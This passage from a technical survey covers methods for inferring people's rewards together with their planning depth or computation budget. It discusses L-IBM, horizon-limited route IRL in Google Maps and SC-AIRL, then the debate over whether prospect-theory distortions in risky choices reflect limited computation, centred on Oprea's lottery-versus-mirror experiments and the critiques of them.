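Pruning therefore belongs partly to the limited-computation models and partly to the distorted-reward models. The person loses information because she stops computing, but she stops because of how she evaluates what she has just seen. To infer when she will stop, an observer must also infer which outcomes she regards as large losses. If she judges losses from a reference point, as in CPT, a change in that point could change how far ahead she looks.

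## Inferring a person's reward and computation budget together

Researchers who study planning depth in the laboratory usually set the rewards themselves, so they only have to infer how far ahead people look. An IRL observer often knows neither the reward nor the person's inference budget. Jacob and colleagues designed the latent inference budget model (L-IBM) to infer both from the same choices.

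### A likelihood summed over budgets

L-IBM describes every recorded choice in two steps:

1. Person i draws a budget b from her own distribution, p(b | ηᵢ). For example, she might look two moves ahead 70 percent of the time and ten moves ahead the other 30 percent.
2. She plans with the reward R until the budget runs out, then takes action a in state s with probability P(a | s; R, b).

The observer sees her action but not her budget, and so has to average over the budgets she might have had:

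$$P(a \mid s; R, \eta_i) = \sum_b p(b \mid \eta_i)\, P(a \mid s; R, b)$$

The observer multiplies these probabilities over all the recorded choices to get the likelihood of the record, then searches for the reward and the budget parameters η that make the record most probable. This gives a single best estimate rather than a full posterior over rewards.

Jacob and colleagues assume that the people in a dataset share one reward and differ only in their budgets. This assumption suits chess players, who nearly all want to win, better than it suits cyclists choosing a route home. It also makes inference easier, because the observer can learn the most about the shared reward from people who plan far ahead, and then infer where the others stopped planning. If everyone had a different reward, the observer would have to infer both reward and budget from each person's own choices.

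People can also save effort by learning less about their situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a method by Hoiles and colleagues (2020) for cases where information about the state a person is in has a cost. The method recovers the reward and the information cost together, much as L-IBM recovers the reward and the planning budget.

### One run for every budget

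To compute the sum, the observer needs the planner's action probabilities at every possible budget. Running the planner separately for budgets of 1 to 20 would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using anytime algorithms, which can stop after any step and return a usable answer. They define an anytime algorithm as one that computes a series of inference states f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, each from the previous one in a fixed amount of time, and can choose an action from any of them. A single run of 20 steps therefore gives the action probabilities for all 20 budgets, so computing the whole sum takes no longer than computing its last term.

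They use three procedures of this kind. In a maze, the planner keeps a list of the places it can reach and how good they look, and each step adds neighbouring places it has not yet explored. The list can grow, so later steps may take longer, but a search to depth 20 must still pass through all the smaller depths. In a language game, each round of reasoning about the other player starts from the result of the previous round. In chess, Monte Carlo tree search adds one position at a time to a tree of possible continuations.

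The method saves no computation if people use different procedures for quick and careful decisions. For example, someone might follow a rule of thumb when she is in a hurry and do a full calculation when she has time. Continuing the rule of thumb would not lead to the full calculation, so the observer would have to run both procedures.

### Two choices worked through

Suppose a woman in a maze can leave by exit A or exit B, and walking does not reduce her reward. When both exits are within two steps, she picks B. When A is still close but B is six steps away, she picks A.

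The observer considers budgets of two and six steps and gives equal prior probability to all four combinations of preference and budget. When planning, she assigns no value to an exit beyond her budget. She takes the action that looks best to her with probability 0.9.

| Preferred exit | Budget | Probability of choosing B when both are close | Probability of choosing A when B is six steps away | Product | Posterior |
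|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| B | 6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.083 |
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.083 |
| A | 6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.083 |

The probability that she prefers B is the sum of the first two rows, about 0.83. An observer who assumed a budget of six would see her two choices as contradictory. This observer would compare only the second and fourth rows, which are equal, and would give each preference a probability of 0.5.

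The evidence that she prefers B comes from the easy choice. From the harder choice alone, the observer would give B a probability of only 0.36, because she would pick A under three of the four combinations. Once the easy choice has shown that she probably prefers B, the harder choice becomes evidence of a small budget.

In the table, she has the same budget on both occasions, whereas L-IBM draws a new one for each choice. This difference doesn't change the results here because her budget does not affect the first choice. Jacob and colleagues suggest using such an inference to give a targeted hint. If an assistant thinks she wants B but can't see that far ahead, it could tell her which way to turn at the start.

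### Short foresight or impatience

The hint would be useless to someone who knows where B is but doesn't want to wait for it. Suppose A is worth 1, B is worth 1.5, and she discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. When both exits are one step away, B has a discounted value of 1.35 and A has 0.9, so she chooses B. When B is six steps away, its discounted value is only 0.80, so she chooses A. An impatient planner with perfect foresight therefore makes the same two choices as a patient one who looks only two steps ahead.

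A planning horizon is still different from a discount factor. To prove this, Kim and colleagues compare the weights that a planner gives to rewards at each delay k. With a horizon of h steps, the weight is zero for every k from h onwards. With a discount factor γ′ between 0 and 1, the weight is cγ′ᵏ for some positive scale c, which is small at long delays but never zero. So the two sets of weights differ at every delay from h onwards, whatever the values of c and γ′.

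Further choices can show this difference. If B's reward rises to 10, the impatient woman will walk the six steps, because B is now worth 5.3 to her. The woman who plans two steps ahead still heads for A. If both exits instead move three steps further away, the discount shrinks both values by the same factor, so the impatient woman still prefers A. The woman who plans two steps ahead now has no preference, because both exits are beyond her planning range.

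These tests work best if a person ignores everything beyond her horizon. If she has a rough estimate of what lies there, she may respond to the larger reward too. The distinction is also less clear if her search has a constant chance of stopping after each move, as in the simplest model of Huys and colleagues.

### Simulated mazes

Jacob and colleagues first tested L-IBM on their five simulated maze agents, each with its own search depth. They generated the agents' routes with the same model they then fitted, so the test shows whether the method works when its assumptions are exactly right. L-IBM predicted 44 percent of the agents' next moves correctly, compared with 20 percent for the Boltzmann model, 16 percent for a model with a fixed depth of 20 and 5 percent for a model with no search.

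The size of the advantage means little, because a random guess among four directions would be right 25 percent of the time. The Boltzmann model in this test values each direction by the reward at the best exit it leads to, regardless of the route's length. If an agent can turn around, every direction leads to the best exit, so the model gives them all the same probability. A Boltzmann model with a penalty for each step would have been a stronger baseline.

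The inferred budgets are more impressive, because L-IBM recovered the agents' five search depths almost perfectly. The fitted Boltzmann coefficients, which represent noise, did not differ significantly between the agents, so they did not capture how far ahead each agent looked.

Because the inferred budgets were accurate, Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors entirely to errors in the inferred rewards. If they are right, the method inferred the budgets more accurately than the rewards, which are what an IRL observer usually wants. But the simulated agents choose partly at random, so even an observer who knew their exact rewards would mispredict some moves. Comparing the inferred exit rewards with the true ones would settle the question, but they made this comparison only for the budgets.

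### Colour names and chess moves

The first human data came from a colour-naming game recorded by Monroe and colleagues (2017). A speaker sees three colours and describes one of them, and a listener tries to click on it. The data cover 46,994 rounds in 948 games. The budget is the number of steps of reasoning about the other player, and a neural network learns the literal meanings of the words at the same time. The Boltzmann model used for comparison always takes one step of reasoning and varies how consistently the speaker picks the most helpful description.

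In chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines. Jacob and colleagues used about six million moves from the website Lichess to train a network that judges positions and suggests likely human moves. They then fitted the budgets on 50,000 further moves and tested the predictions on 12,040. For comparison, they used a tree search with a fixed budget and varied how strongly it favours the network's suggested moves.

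They fitted a budget distribution to each group of players or situations, not to each individual. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Prediction | Grouped by | L-IBM | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour the speaker meant | Success rate of the pair | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Colour the speaker meant | Difficulty of the round | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| Colour the listener picked | Success rate of the pair | 83.1 | 82.3 |
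| Colour the listener picked | Difficulty of the round | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| Next chess move | Player's rating | 44.17 | 43.77 |
| Next chess move | Opponent's rating | 44.17 | 43.84 |
| Next chess move | Time allowed | 44.15 | 43.61 |

In the colour game, L-IBM has no consistent advantage. The test set contains about 4,700 rounds, so the difference between 84.0 and 83.9 percent is about five rounds. A literal listener, who doesn't reason about the speaker, identifies the intended colour 83.3 percent of the time, more often than L-IBM does when the rounds are grouped by difficulty. Jacob and colleagues explain that even a literal listener can see all three colours, so further reasoning can add little.

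L-IBM was more accurate in all three chess comparisons, but the comparisons used the same test moves, so they are not independent evidence. The largest difference was 0.54 percentage points, or about 65 of 12,040 moves. A network that imitated human moves without searching was right 42.06 percent of the time, and a search of 100 positions raised this to 43.64 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from modelling search, and inferring how much each group searches added about half a percentage point.

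The inferred budgets varied plausibly. In the colour game, L-IBM inferred reasoning about the listener only in the hardest rounds. It classed the least successful pairs as purely literal and the more successful ones as a mixture of literal speech and reasoning about the listener. In chess, the budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the whole game, which ranged from under half a minute to 25 minutes or more. The comparison model showed a similar but weaker trend, in which stronger players relied more on search and less on the moves the network suggested.

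The link between the chess budgets and time is the best evidence that the budgets measure how much players compute, because the clock limits how much anyone can calculate. This evidence is less direct than that from Keramati and colleagues, who set the time limits for two groups of volunteers. Players on a chess website choose their own time format, so those who prefer slow games may differ from the others in other ways.

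Neither human test checks whether L-IBM recovers what people want. In the colour game, the method learns the meanings of words but assumes that the speaker wants the listener to pick the right colour. In chess, Jacob and colleagues assumed that the players wanted to win and trained the network that evaluates positions before fitting the budgets, so the test does not infer budgets and values jointly. The results support L-IBM as a way to measure how much people compute, but they do not show that allowing for a budget gives a more accurate estimate of the reward.

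### A ten-step horizon for route choice

IRL on real road networks also uses planning horizons, for a practical reason. Considering every possible route is expensive when the map has hundreds of millions of road segments, while finding the single best route is cheap. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) combined the two in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. Their method, receding horizon inverse planning, models a driver's route in four steps:

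1. It finds the best route from every road segment to the destination under the current guess at the reward.
2. It works backwards for H rounds. In each round, a segment's value becomes the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its options' values, so good alternatives count as well as the best one.
3. It lets the driver choose by the Boltzmann formula for H steps and then follow the best route the rest of the way.
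4. It compares the predicted route with the recorded one and adjusts the reward to make the recorded route more likely.

When H is unlimited, this becomes the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues. When H = 1, it becomes Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, which compares the options at each turn by the best route that follows each one.

Barnes and colleagues trained the method on 110 million routes and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the whole recorded route. The method was 15.9 percent more accurate for cars, and 24.1 percent for two-wheelers such as mopeds, than predicting the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties. It improved on the next-best IRL method by only 0.4 and 0.2 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning a reward rather than from the horizon, which mainly reduced training time. At H = 10, the method trained 70 percent faster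 than the maximum-entropy method and was slightly more accurate.

Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may also consider every route within some horizon and approximate beyond it. This would explain the slight gain in accuracy, but their model describes such a person oddly, because its driver chooses with some noise for the first ten steps and then follows the best route without error for any distance. The second part would be harder for a person than the first, although it is easier for a computer. They contrast their method with an earlier one by MacGlashan and Littman (2015), which assumes no reward beyond the horizon and so is closer to unfinished planning. Barnes and colleagues also chose the horizon, H, themselves and used the same value for everyone, so it reflects their own computing budget and was not inferred from the drivers' behavior.

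A method can predict routes accurately without describing drivers' preferences accurately, as a case from Nottingham illustrates. The map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the method learned a large positive reward for that segment. This reward corrected the prediction, but it would have done so even if drivers had no particular preference for the road.

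### Depth that changes with the situation

A person may look further ahead at a busy junction than on an empty road. Kim and colleagues designed state-conditional adversarial IRL (SC-AIRL) to infer such changes. They used it to model people crossing a simulated road and overtaking on a simulated highway.

SC-AIRL extends adversarial IRL (AIRL), in which two neural networks train against each other. A policy produces actions, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the participant and not from the policy:

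$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{r(s,a)}}{e^{r(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here π is the policy and r is the learned reward. Training raises r for actions that the participant takes more often than the policy does, and the policy then adapts to the new reward. For each participant separately, SC-AIRL works as follows:

1. It starts with one reward and four policies, each with its own planning depth. The depths are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for the road crossing and 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps for the highway, where a step lasts 0.2 seconds.
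2. It trains each policy on the sum of the learned reward over that policy's depth. A separate network called a critic estimates the value of everything that comes later.
3. It updates the reward by comparing the participant's actions with an equal mixture of the four policies, and repeats steps 2 and 3 for thousands of rounds.
4. It freezes the reward and the policies and fits a router, a small network that gives each depth a probability p(h | s) in every state.

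The predicted action probabilities are then

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_h p(h \mid s)\,\pi^h(a \mid s)$$

This is the same kind of sum as in L-IBM, except that the probability of each budget depends on the situation.

For all four policies to share one reward, Kim and colleagues had to remove a term that standard AIRL allows. This term, called potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′, where Φ is a learned score for each state. Over h steps, the scores in the middle cancel:

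$$\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k \left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+k+1}) - \Phi(s_{t+k})\right] = \gamma^h \Phi(s_{t+h}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over an unlimited horizon, the first term on the right goes to zero if Φ is bounded. The second term depends only on the starting state, so shaping does not change the best policy in this case. With a short horizon, the first term remains as a bonus that depends on the final state. Planners with depths of 3 and 10 would receive different bonuses from the same reward, so Kim and colleagues set Φ to zero.

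### Where the better predictions come from

SC-AIRL predicted held-out actions better than standard AIRL in both tasks, and results from intermediate versions show which parts of the method helped. The table gives the share of held-out actions that each model rated most probable.

| Model | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL, no depth limit | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One depth for every state | 0.610 | 0.654 |
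| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| SC-AIRL, mixture depends on the state | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Direct copying of actions, no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

For the road crossing, most of the improvement came from limiting the depth, and letting it vary with the state added 0.030. On the highway, variation with the state mattered more and added 0.043. Kim and colleagues also tried standard AIRL without the shaping term, still with unlimited depth. Accuracy barely changed for the road crossing but rose to 0.644 on the highway, so some of the highway improvement in the second row may be unrelated to foresight.

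Mixing several policies can also improve predictions for reasons unrelated to planning. In one training run on the highway data, a single depth scored 0.651, an equal mixture of all four scored 0.688, and the fitted router scored 0.720. The equal mixture weights the policies the same way in every state, so it can't capture when a participant looks further ahead. It may do better than a single depth because the errors of separately trained policies partly cancel. The router's gain over the equal mixture is better evidence that depth varies with the state, but a router could also improve predictions by picking whichever policy happens to fit best in each state.

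Direct copying predicted actions better than SC-AIRL in both tasks. On the highway, participants did nothing at 79.4 percent of the held-out moments, so always predicting inaction would also have beaten SC-AIRL. Accuracy on single actions is therefore a poor measure of how well a method models a driver who mostly keeps going straight. When Kim and colleagues simulated road crossings with the fitted policies, the standard AIRL policy waited 15.5 percentage points less often than the participants did, and the SC-AIRL policy 4.9 points less often.

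Kim and colleagues also tried training the router together with the reward. Accuracy on the training data was 0.726, compared with 0.768 when they fitted the router afterwards, so they kept the stages separate. They therefore estimate the reward with every depth weighted equally, and do not revise it once the router has estimated a participant's foresight. An L-IBM observer who infers reward and budget jointly would use the evidence about a participant's budget to revise its estimate of her reward.

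### The inferred rewards

A better model of planning could lead to a very different reward. Kim and colleagues tested this by comparing the rewards that the two methods assigned to the same actions in the same states. The average correlation was 0.75 for the road crossing and 0.86 for the highway. Rewards from two runs of SC-AIRL with different random starting points correlated at about 0.80 and 0.87. Changing the model of planning therefore altered the reward only slightly more than retraining with the same one did.

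Agreement between methods does not show that either reward is right, since both could share an error. Kim and colleagues call the learned reward a descriptor of value within one environment, not the participant's true reward, and do not use it to predict behaviour in another environment. They also added known task rewards while training the policies, including a penalty of up to 100 for a collision at the road crossing. Some of the policies' cautious behaviour around cars therefore comes from this added penalty.

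The learned reward is still more than a copy of the participants' behaviour. Kim and colleagues divided the road-crossing data into ten kinds of situation by the participant's position and distance to the nearest car. In all ten, the learned reward was higher for moving forward than for waiting, although participants waited more often in six. An observer who assumed that people prefer their most frequent action would have concluded that they wanted to stand still in those six. An observer with a model of planning can instead attribute the waiting to what might happen after a step into the road.

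### What the inferred depth measures

The depths in SC-AIRL do not directly count how many steps a participant imagined. During training, a policy learns from the errors

$$\delta_t = r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V^h(s_{t+1}) - V^h(s_t)$$

where Vʰ is the critic's estimate for depth h. A policy of depth h judges an action by a weighted sum of h successive errors. If the critic knew the exact long-run value of every state under that policy, all the errors after the first would average zero, and every depth would judge the action the same way. Kim and colleagues point this out themselves. Depth makes a difference in their method because the critics are imperfect, and it determines how much a policy relies on learned rewards before it relies on the critic's estimate.

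The policies did behave differently, and some of the differences resemble foresight. On the highway, the deeper policies braked more, accelerated less and crashed less often. In one training run, the policy with a depth of 12 crashed in 87 percent of episodes and the one with a depth of 24 in 78 percent. Near other cars, the router gave more weight to the deeper policies on the highway but to the shallower ones at the road crossing. At the crossing, the shallower policies made fewer backward and sideways moves.

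The choice of depths also doesn't seem to determine the results. When Kim and colleagues trained the road-crossing model with depths of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 instead, the participants' average depths correlated at 0.69 with the original ones, and the rewards had a median correlation of 0.85.

Kim and colleagues compared people's planning depths with their questionnaire answers to test whether the depths reflect lasting traits. At the road crossing, people whose depth varied more reported less anxiety (correlation −0.30), but this was no longer significant after controlling for task performance. On the highway, more impulsive people increased their depth more near other cars (correlation 0.29, or 0.42 after controlling for performance). The corresponding correlation at the road crossing was −0.18 and not significant. The researchers argue that the signs can differ because people generally planned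 more deeply near cars on the highway and less deeply at the crossing, and impulsive people shifted further in the usual direction for each task.

These links are too fragile to show that the router measures a person's foresight. The highway measure correlated at only 0.17 to 0.28 between training runs with different random starting points. The researchers chose how long to fit the router partly by how reliable the depth measures were across runs. With another fitting procedure that stopped early, the correlation with anxiety in one run was almost exactly zero. Kim and colleagues suggest testing the router more directly by putting the same participants under time pressure and seeing whether their inferred depth changes.

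## Whether distorted choices are themselves a product of limited computation

A person who follows cumulative prospect theory (CPT) will pay more than $2.50 for a 10 percent chance of winning $25. CPT describes this as overweighting a small probability but does not explain the cause. She may like long shots, or she may find the gamble hard to value. To value it carefully, she has to combine an amount with a probability and work out how much risk she is willing to bear. If she takes a shortcut instead, and the shortcut always errs in the same direction, her choices can fit CPT even though she only wants more money on average.

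Psychologists and economists have proposed several such shortcuts. If one of these proposals is right, reward distortion is partly an effect of limited computation, and an observer who treats it as a fixed trait will misjudge the same person when she has more time to think.

### Noisy impressions of amounts

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, start from how people perceive numbers. The difference between 10 and 20 seems about as large as the difference between 100 and 200, which suggests that the mind registers amounts on a logarithmic scale. In their model it also registers them imprecisely, with a random error of standard deviation ν. A single impression is unreliable, so the person does best to combine it with her knowledge of what amounts are typical. On the logarithmic scale, her estimate is a weighted average of the two, and the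 impression gets the weight

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \nu^2}$$

where σ is the spread of the amounts she usually meets.

Suppose a typical amount is 20 dollars and κ is 0.8. Leaving aside the random error, she perceives 100 dollars as 72.5 and 130 dollars as 89.4. An 80 percent chance of the larger prize seems worth 71.5, so she takes the certain 100 dollars, although the gamble pays 104 on average. Her reward is linear and she uses the exact probability, but she refuses the gamble because pulling both amounts towards 20 removes proportionally more from the larger one.

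Garcia (2019), in *Predicting Risk Attitudes from the Precision of Mental Magnitude Representation*, gives the choice rule that follows. For a chance p of winning X against a certain amount C, it is

$$P(\text{gamble}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\log(X/C) - \kappa^{-1}\log(1/p)}{\sqrt{2}\,\nu}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the √2 appears because each amount has an independent error. The person is equally likely to choose either option when X/C = (1/p)^(1/κ). If she is offered either a certain 100 dollars or an 80 percent chance of a prize, this happens when the prize is 125 dollars at κ = 1 and 132 dollars at κ = 0.8. Noisier perception therefore makes her choices less consistent and more cautious.

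However, the rule cannot produce all of prospect theory. Because 1/κ is greater than one, she demands better than fair odds at every probability. At κ = 0.8, she would want a 5 percent chance to pay 42 times the certain amount, when 20 times would be fair. Tversky and Kahneman's students instead overpaid for such chances. The model can explain this only if it also includes noise in the perception of probabilities.

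### Answers pulled towards fifty-fifty

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, apply a similar idea to probabilities. Someone who is unsure how to turn a probability into a decision starts from an intermediate default and adjusts too little. With two possible outcomes, the natural default is even odds. Their measure, cognitive uncertainty, is how unsure people are that they have chosen the best option for themselves. As an example, they cite Barack Obama, who in 2011 called it a coin flip when intelligence officers gave him estimates between 30 and 95 percent that Osama bin Laden was in a certain compound.

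Suppose a person moves every probability one fifth of the way towards 50 percent. A 10 percent chance becomes 18 percent and a 90 percent chance becomes 82 percent. If she values money linearly, a 10 percent chance of 25 dollars is worth 4.50 dollars to her instead of 2.50, and a 90 percent chance is worth 20.50 instead of 22.50. The same shift applies to losses, so this error alone produces all four parts of the fourfold pattern.

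The default need not be exactly one half. In this simple version, a person perceives a probability correctly only when it equals the default, and the median weighting function of 1992 leaves probabilities unchanged at about 34 percent. The mechanism also does not explain loss aversion in an even gamble, because a shift toward one half leaves a 50 percent chance unchanged.

### A few samples, mostly of extreme outcomes

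*Overrepresentation of Extreme Events in Decision Making Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) models a person who imagines a few possible outcomes and averages them. If she imagined outcomes as often as they occur, she would usually overlook a rare disaster. She does better if she imagines extreme outcomes more often than they occur and gives each of them less weight in the average.

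In a simplified version, the chance that she thinks of an outcome is proportional to its probability times its distance from the average. For a 10 percent chance of 25 dollars, the average is 2.50 dollars. The win gets 0.1 × 22.50 = 2.25 and the miss gets 0.9 × 2.50 = 2.25, so she thinks of each outcome half the time. To correct for this, she weights every imagined win by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and every miss by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, then divides by the total weight.

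With one sample, there is no other sample to weigh it against, so her estimate is either 25 or 0. With two samples, her estimate is 25 a quarter of the time, 2.50 half the time and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average estimates.

| Samples | 10% chance of 25 dollars | 90% chance of 25 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.50 | 12.50 |
| 2 | 7.50 | 17.50 |
| 10 | 2.95 | 22.05 |
| Unlimited | 2.50 | 22.50 |

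This is an anytime algorithm, and the number of samples is her inference budget. The distortion comes entirely from stopping early. The illustration assumes she knows the average before she starts, whereas a real person would have to use a rough guess at a typical outcome.

More time would affect a person's choices differently under each of the three mechanisms. In the first, looking at the amounts for longer helps only if it gives her a more precise impression of them. In the second, thinking for longer helps only if it makes her surer of her answer. In the third, drawing more samples removes the bias.

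### Lotteries with the risk removed

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested whether people make the same errors when nothing is uncertain. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 10 boxes held $25 each and 90 were empty. Under the lottery rule, a set paid the amount in one box chosen at random. Under the mirror rule, it paid the total in all the boxes divided by 100, so this set paid exactly $2.50.

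A mirror involves as much information as its lottery but no risk, so a person's attitude to risk doesn't affect its value. If a mirror pays $2.50 for sure and someone values it at $4.50, she is willing to give up a certain $4.50 to get a certain $2.50.

Each participant valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, one block after the other in random order. Eight of the lotteries tested the fourfold pattern, with a gain or a loss of 25 dollars in 10, 25, 75 or 90 of the boxes, and two more had the same gain or loss in 50 boxes. In the last two, half the boxes held a loss of 10 or 15 dollars and the other half held a gain, and participants chose the smallest gain for which they would prefer the boxes to nothing. A participant who turns down a gain of 14 dollars against a loss of 10 looks loss-averse in the lottery, but in the mirror she is turning down a certain (14 − 10)/2 = 2 dollars.

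Oprea recruited the main sample of 184 people online in April 2023. Their valuations of both lotteries and mirrors showed the fourfold pattern and loss aversion. On average, the fourfold pattern was 97 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80 percent as strong. Attitudes to risk alone would be expected to produce the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14 percent of participants showed this result. For 59 percent, the patterns appeared in mirrors and were no stronger in lotteries.

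Oprea relies most on a comparison between individuals. People whose mirror valuations deviated more in the direction predicted by prospect theory also deviated more in their lottery valuations, with a correlation of 0.62. He concludes that people use similar shortcuts to value both. He argues that lottery valuations are a poor way to measure people's attitudes to risk, but he does not claim that people are indifferent to it.

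Three further groups took modified versions:

- For 90 people, Oprea simplified the arithmetic by using four boxes in place of 100, and in some tasks prizes of 20 dollars. This had little effect.
- For 100 people, he used another standard method of eliciting values. The change of method altered valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.
- For 113 students, he gave more training and five times the incentive. The fourfold pattern became substantially weaker in both lotteries and mirrors. It was 82 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was only 54 percent as strong.

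The second result is a reason for caution when inferring rewards from stated values. If those values depend more on how people are asked than on whether the payment is risky, the fitted parameters reflect the questionnaire as well as the person.

### Difficulty or confusion

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data, posted a critique in February 2025 and revised it in July. In *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, Wu (2025) summarises their view that the similarity between mirrors and lotteries is mostly a result of a confusing design. Before the valuations, participants answered four multiple-choice questions about the payment rule for lotteries and four about the rule for mirrors. Three quarters made at least one mistake. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors at exactly the amount the mirrors paid out and valued lotteries as prospect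 theory predicts.

Many participants also gave answers that make no sense under either payment rule. In a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Simonsohn reports that 21 percent valued a set with fewer prizes above one with more, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies of lotteries. Even among people who made no mistakes on the questions, the rate was 12.4 percent.

Careless answers can make average valuations look like those prospect theory predicts. Suppose 10 of 100 boxes contain 25 dollars each, and four in five people correctly value a randomly chosen box at 2.50, while the fifth picks a number between 0 and 25 at random. The random answers average 12.50, so the overall mean is 4.50. If 90 boxes contain the money, the mean is 20.50. Someone who shifts every probability one fifth of the way towards 50 percent would give the same two values. The mean therefore cannot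 show whether everyone makes the same systematic error or most people make none, but the median can, since with 10 boxes it is 4.50 in the first case and 2.50 in the second.

Random answers can also produce the correlation across individuals, because someone who clicks carelessly will do so in both blocks and will appear to follow prospect theory in both.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replies that the questions were meant to train participants, not to test them. Participants received feedback and could not continue until they had the right answer. The error rate fell by more than half over the questions about mirrors. Only 12 percent of all errors were both on the last question and of the kind a person would make if she mistook a mirror for a lottery. He thinks the total number of errors mainly measures participants' effort.

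Oprea also shows that the result for error-free participants depends on the choice of statistic. Their mean valuations of mirrors still deviated in the direction of prospect theory in every task, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries was about as strong as before. When people misjudged a mirror, they erred in that direction about three times as often as in the opposite direction. He argues that the median does not reflect this asymmetry.

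Random answers would also produce this asymmetry, so it does not settle the matter. Someone who picks a number at random between 0 and 25 will overvalue a set worth 2.50 in 90 percent of cases, and a set worth 6.25 in 75 percent. Oprea replies that such behaviour is one of the shortcuts he set out to measure. Both sides therefore agree that careless valuation can look like prospect theory, but they disagree about how common it was in earlier studies. Oprea's data are a poor guide to that because they contain an unusually high rate of senseless answers.

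In a second post, *“Complexity” 2*, Simonsohn (2025) defends using the median, arguing that it describes more people than the mean does. Only 3 percent of error-free participants valued the mirror with 10 full boxes at close to the mean. He now prefers to count the people who show each pattern, and by that measure too, most error-free participants followed prospect theory in lotteries but not in mirrors.

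Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, screens participants differently and reports a similar result. Participants who valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 such boxes produced most of the anomalies in mirrors, and the others' valuations were much closer to the true amounts.

A simple choice between two options avoids the problem of the scale. Someone who chooses at random between $2.50 and a 10 percent chance of $25 will take the gamble half the time, so she looks indifferent rather than fond of long shots. Noisy rationality already covers this kind of error. In an experiment by Wu that Data Colada describes, people chose lotteries more often when the gain was unlikely than when it was likely, but showed no such difference with mirrors. Ferdinand Vieider ran a similar comparison but, according to Oprea, found nearly identical choices for lotteries and mirrors. Oprea adds that few of Vieider's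 participants gave senseless answers, so carelessness is a less convincing explanation there.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in Oprea's title. Some people produce the patterns of prospect theory even when they value payments that carry no risk, so we cannot infer an attitude to risk just from the patterns. But many of the participants who best understood the task treated risk differently from complexity alone, and a general difficulty with valuing boxes does not explain this difference.

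### Testing whether the distortion shrinks

The two readings make different predictions about a person who gets more time, practice or help. Under the sampling model, a woman values a 10 percent chance of 25 dollars at 7.50 on average if she draws two samples, and at 2.95 if she draws ten. An observer who assumed that 7.50 reflected her true preferences would conclude that she loves long shots. Her reward is the same in both cases, so the observer should give more weight to choices she had time to consider, and correct for the effect of haste on the others. If she really enjoys long shots, more samples will not bring her valuation down to the gamble's expected value of 2.50.

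Some of the best evidence that limited computation distorts choices comes from the effects of practice. Oprea cites experiments by Van de Kuilen and Wakker in which probability weighting and the preference for certainty faded as people gained experience. Such experiments need care, because a risk-averse person may sensibly accept a gamble she will play many times, without having corrected any mistake.

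Studies of mental effort suggest the same conclusion. Oprea found more pronounced prospect-theory patterns in people who decided quickly, contradicted themselves on repeated tasks or did poorly on short reasoning problems. He also cites work in which adding outcomes to a lottery made people depart further from its average payoff. These are mostly correlations, and careless answering could explain several of them. The weaker pattern among his students is closer to an experimental test, but he changed the participants, training and pay all at once. The experiment in Beijing showed that high pay alone does not remove the distortion, at least for small probabilities.

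Help with the calculation has changed people's valuations less than a simple computational account would predict. Making the arithmetic easier barely changed them, and Oprea cites three studies, from 1969 to 2020, in which showing people a lottery's average payoff also had little effect. If people's only difficulty were multiplying an amount by a probability, giving them the answer should have removed the distortion. Professional experience doesn't seem to be enough to remove it either, since Tversky and Kahneman found a strong preference for certainty among money managers.

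Oprea argues that knowing the average payoff is enough to value a mirror but not a lottery, because the person still has to work out how much she minds the risk. This is plausible, but it makes his account harder to refute. If a distortion persists after the person calculates the average correctly, an observer can no longer treat it as evidence of a preference, because some other part of the valuation might still be too difficult for her.

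The source of a person's uncertainty also affects what more thinking would reveal. In their *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, Enke and Graeber list two possible sources of cognitive uncertainty: uncertainty about one's own preferences and uncertainty about how to combine the parts of a problem. Further thought may bring out a settled reward in someone who is unsure how to combine an amount and a probability. But someone who is unsure how much she minds risk may be forming her preference as she thinks, in which case her hurried choices are not distorted versions of a reward she already had.

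The way people learn the odds can even reverse the distortion. Hertwig and colleagues found that people tend to underweight rare outcomes when they learn the odds by drawing repeatedly from a gamble instead of reading a description, a result Oprea also cites. Neither a fixed taste for long shots nor a shortcut that always overweights them explains this. An observer would have to know how a person learned the odds before correcting for the distortion in her choices.

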